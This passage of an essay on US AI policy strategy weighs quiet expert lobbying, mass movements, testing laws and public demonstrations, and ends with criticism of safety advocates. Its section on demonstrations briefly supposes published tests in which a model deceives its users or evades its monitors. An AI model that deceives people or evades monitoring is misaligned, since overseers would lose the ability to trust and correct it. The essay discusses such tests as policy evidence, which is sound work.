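For years, many AI safety specialists preferred to work with officials in private, partly because they feared that public attention would set off a race to build more powerful systems. Some still want to keep the issue out of the news for as long as possible and pass modest laws in the meantime. This approach fits what Simon Bazelon and Matthew Yglesias called "Secret Congress" in 2021, their observation that the parties cooperate more on subjects few voters follow.

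Gormley and Culpepper would expect experts to do well when an issue draws little public attention, and American regulators of genetically modified crops did so for decades. Congress also passed the ADVANCE Act on nuclear power with little public argument. But Culpepper argued that quiet politics favours business, and AI companies have far more lobbyists than safety groups do. A law passed with little public attention may also have few defenders.

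The advice may also have come too late. After an election in which Democrats made AI one of the main subjects of their ads, advocates can at best keep particular provisions, such as what auditors must report, out of the partisan argument.

Some people who favour quiet work think any issue that gets a lot of public attention in the United States becomes partisan, whatever advocates do. They expect AI to be partisan by 2028, because the country has only two large parties and primary elections reward candidates who attack the other party. In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht, a writer on AI policy, predicts that Democrats will campaign against AI and big technology companies over jobs while Republicans defend the economic record.

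The histories don't support a claim that strong, because several of the five issues were prominent without dividing the parties. But the most recent American example, the locked iPhone, dates from 2016, and the parties have since divided over vaccines. Both parties could also compete in the same direction. Before the midterms, a pro-Trump group attacked Democrats for their links to data centres, and Florida's Republican attorney general advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI.

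### A mass movement

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues the opposite, that ordinary people outside the field ("normies") are the only force strong enough to move the companies. It quotes Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First, who argues that Congress will write AI laws for whichever organised groups show up. A protest against the AI race in San Francisco in March drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men. In a 2025 poll, every demographic group ranked extinction last among its worries about AI. McCoy and others therefore want to organise around jobs, surveillance, children and data centres first, and then draw people's attention to the larger danger.

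Anton Leicht replies in the same article that a movement that takes up every cause may drop the one it began with. He thinks the field's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run campaign could damage both. His worry fits Schattschneider's argument that newcomers to a fight change what it is about.

A dispute over something other than safety can still slow a technology down, as the Calvert Cliffs ruling on environmental review slowed reactor licensing. After the midterms, Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans could affect about 45 percent of planned growth in American data centre capacity. Campaigners worried about electricity bills might delay AI more than any safety bill would. But they would delay useful systems as much as dangerous ones, and companies could build elsewhere. A slower build-out also would not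 by itself require anybody to test a model.

Public anger may also have helped the safety bills. The bills grew stronger after an election in which voters showed their dislike of data centres, though the Democratic majority is enough to explain that.

The movement also has trouble controlling its own language. In April, police arrested a 20-year-old man over a firebomb attack on Altman's house. He had posted in an online group run by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack. The Transformer article responds that organised politics gives frightened people something better to do than commit violence, and points out that decades of climate activism produced little violence against oil executives.

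### Putting expertise into law

Advocates can also try to give experts a permanent place in government before opponents organise. Hawley is glad that the administration already tests some models informally, but he wants a law so that the testing continues. Trahan wants the Commerce Department to do the testing in public, "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus".

The vaccine committee is the best precedent for both how long such laws can protect experts and how quickly one official can get around them. The SAFE AI Act would leave decisions about blocking a model to the Commerce Secretary, whom the president can replace at any time. After the Supreme Court's ruling in June, an independent commission would probably not be much safer.

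The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills might hold up better against a hostile secretary because the testers, like the National Academies, would be outside the government. But if companies choose and pay their testers, the testers have a reason to please them. A law could reduce this problem by having the regulator assign testers and charge the companies.

The dispute over what the Clean Air Act covers shows that exact wording also matters. If Congress wants a regulator to deal with systems that act without human control, the law should probably mention them explicitly.

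Early laws can also fix the wrong rule in place, as European law on genetically modified crops did for gene editing. For example, a law that defined dangerous AI models by the computing power used to train them could soon miss small models that can do the same things. Congress could keep the duty to test in the statute and let the regulator revise the technical thresholds, though this gives more power to whoever runs the regulator.

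### Demonstrations that outsiders can check

Cryptographers have made the best case for this strategy, mostly by example, as when Matt Blaze published his attack on the Clipper chip. AI risk advocates could similarly publish tests in which a model deceives its users or evades its monitors, with enough detail for sceptics to repeat them. Some advocates also want companies to report accidents to a confidential database, as pilots do.

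This would help most with the disagreement among experts, which messaging can't fix. It would also suit politicians who distrust academics, since they wouldn't have to take anyone's word for the result.

Demonstrations have weaknesses that matter more for AI than for codes. A test can show that a model sometimes deceives people, but not how likely a catastrophe is. A company can also fix the particular fault and declare the problem solved. Some of the most persuasive demonstrations, such as a working cyberattack, are too dangerous to publish. Companies also control access to their newest systems. METR said that Anthropic's redactions left the public relying on its judgment "more than we consider ideal".

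The reactor hearings of 1972 brought private doubts into the open. Congress could do the same for AI by giving independent researchers a right of access and protecting employees who speak up. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, one of whom believed all three had lost their jobs for putting safety first.

### Whether advocates should control the agenda

All these strategies assume that AI risk advocates should have more influence. Some critics doubt this and regard the advocates as a specialist faction. Gage's guide lists AI safety as one of six factions in AI politics, alongside technology investors who oppose most regulation, researchers concerned with bias and other present harms, left-wing populists, right-wing populists, and pragmatists who work on the text of bills.

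The Transformer article collects several versions of the complaint. Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make videos about AI safety, objects that a small group of similar people has been deciding for everyone else what counts as a danger. A Brookings Institution article criticised the discussion for favouring abstract future scenarios over harms that marginalised communities already face. Richard Ngo, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, said that outsiders find it hard to trust the field's stated motives when those motives lead to the same results as deliberately seeking power. Hugo Heclo made a similar objection to networks of policy specialists.

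Advocates can use polls to rebut the criticism that an elite is imposing safety concerns on an indifferent public. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs cared less about putting safety first than everyone else. But people can want safe AI and still care more about their jobs than about extinction, so the polls don't give advocates a mandate for their own priorities.

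Advocates also answer that a faction can be right, as Henry Kendall and Daniel Ford were about how little the Atomic Energy Commission knew. Kendall and Ford did not get to write the new rules, but they questioned the Commission's witnesses in public, and the Commission had to answer.
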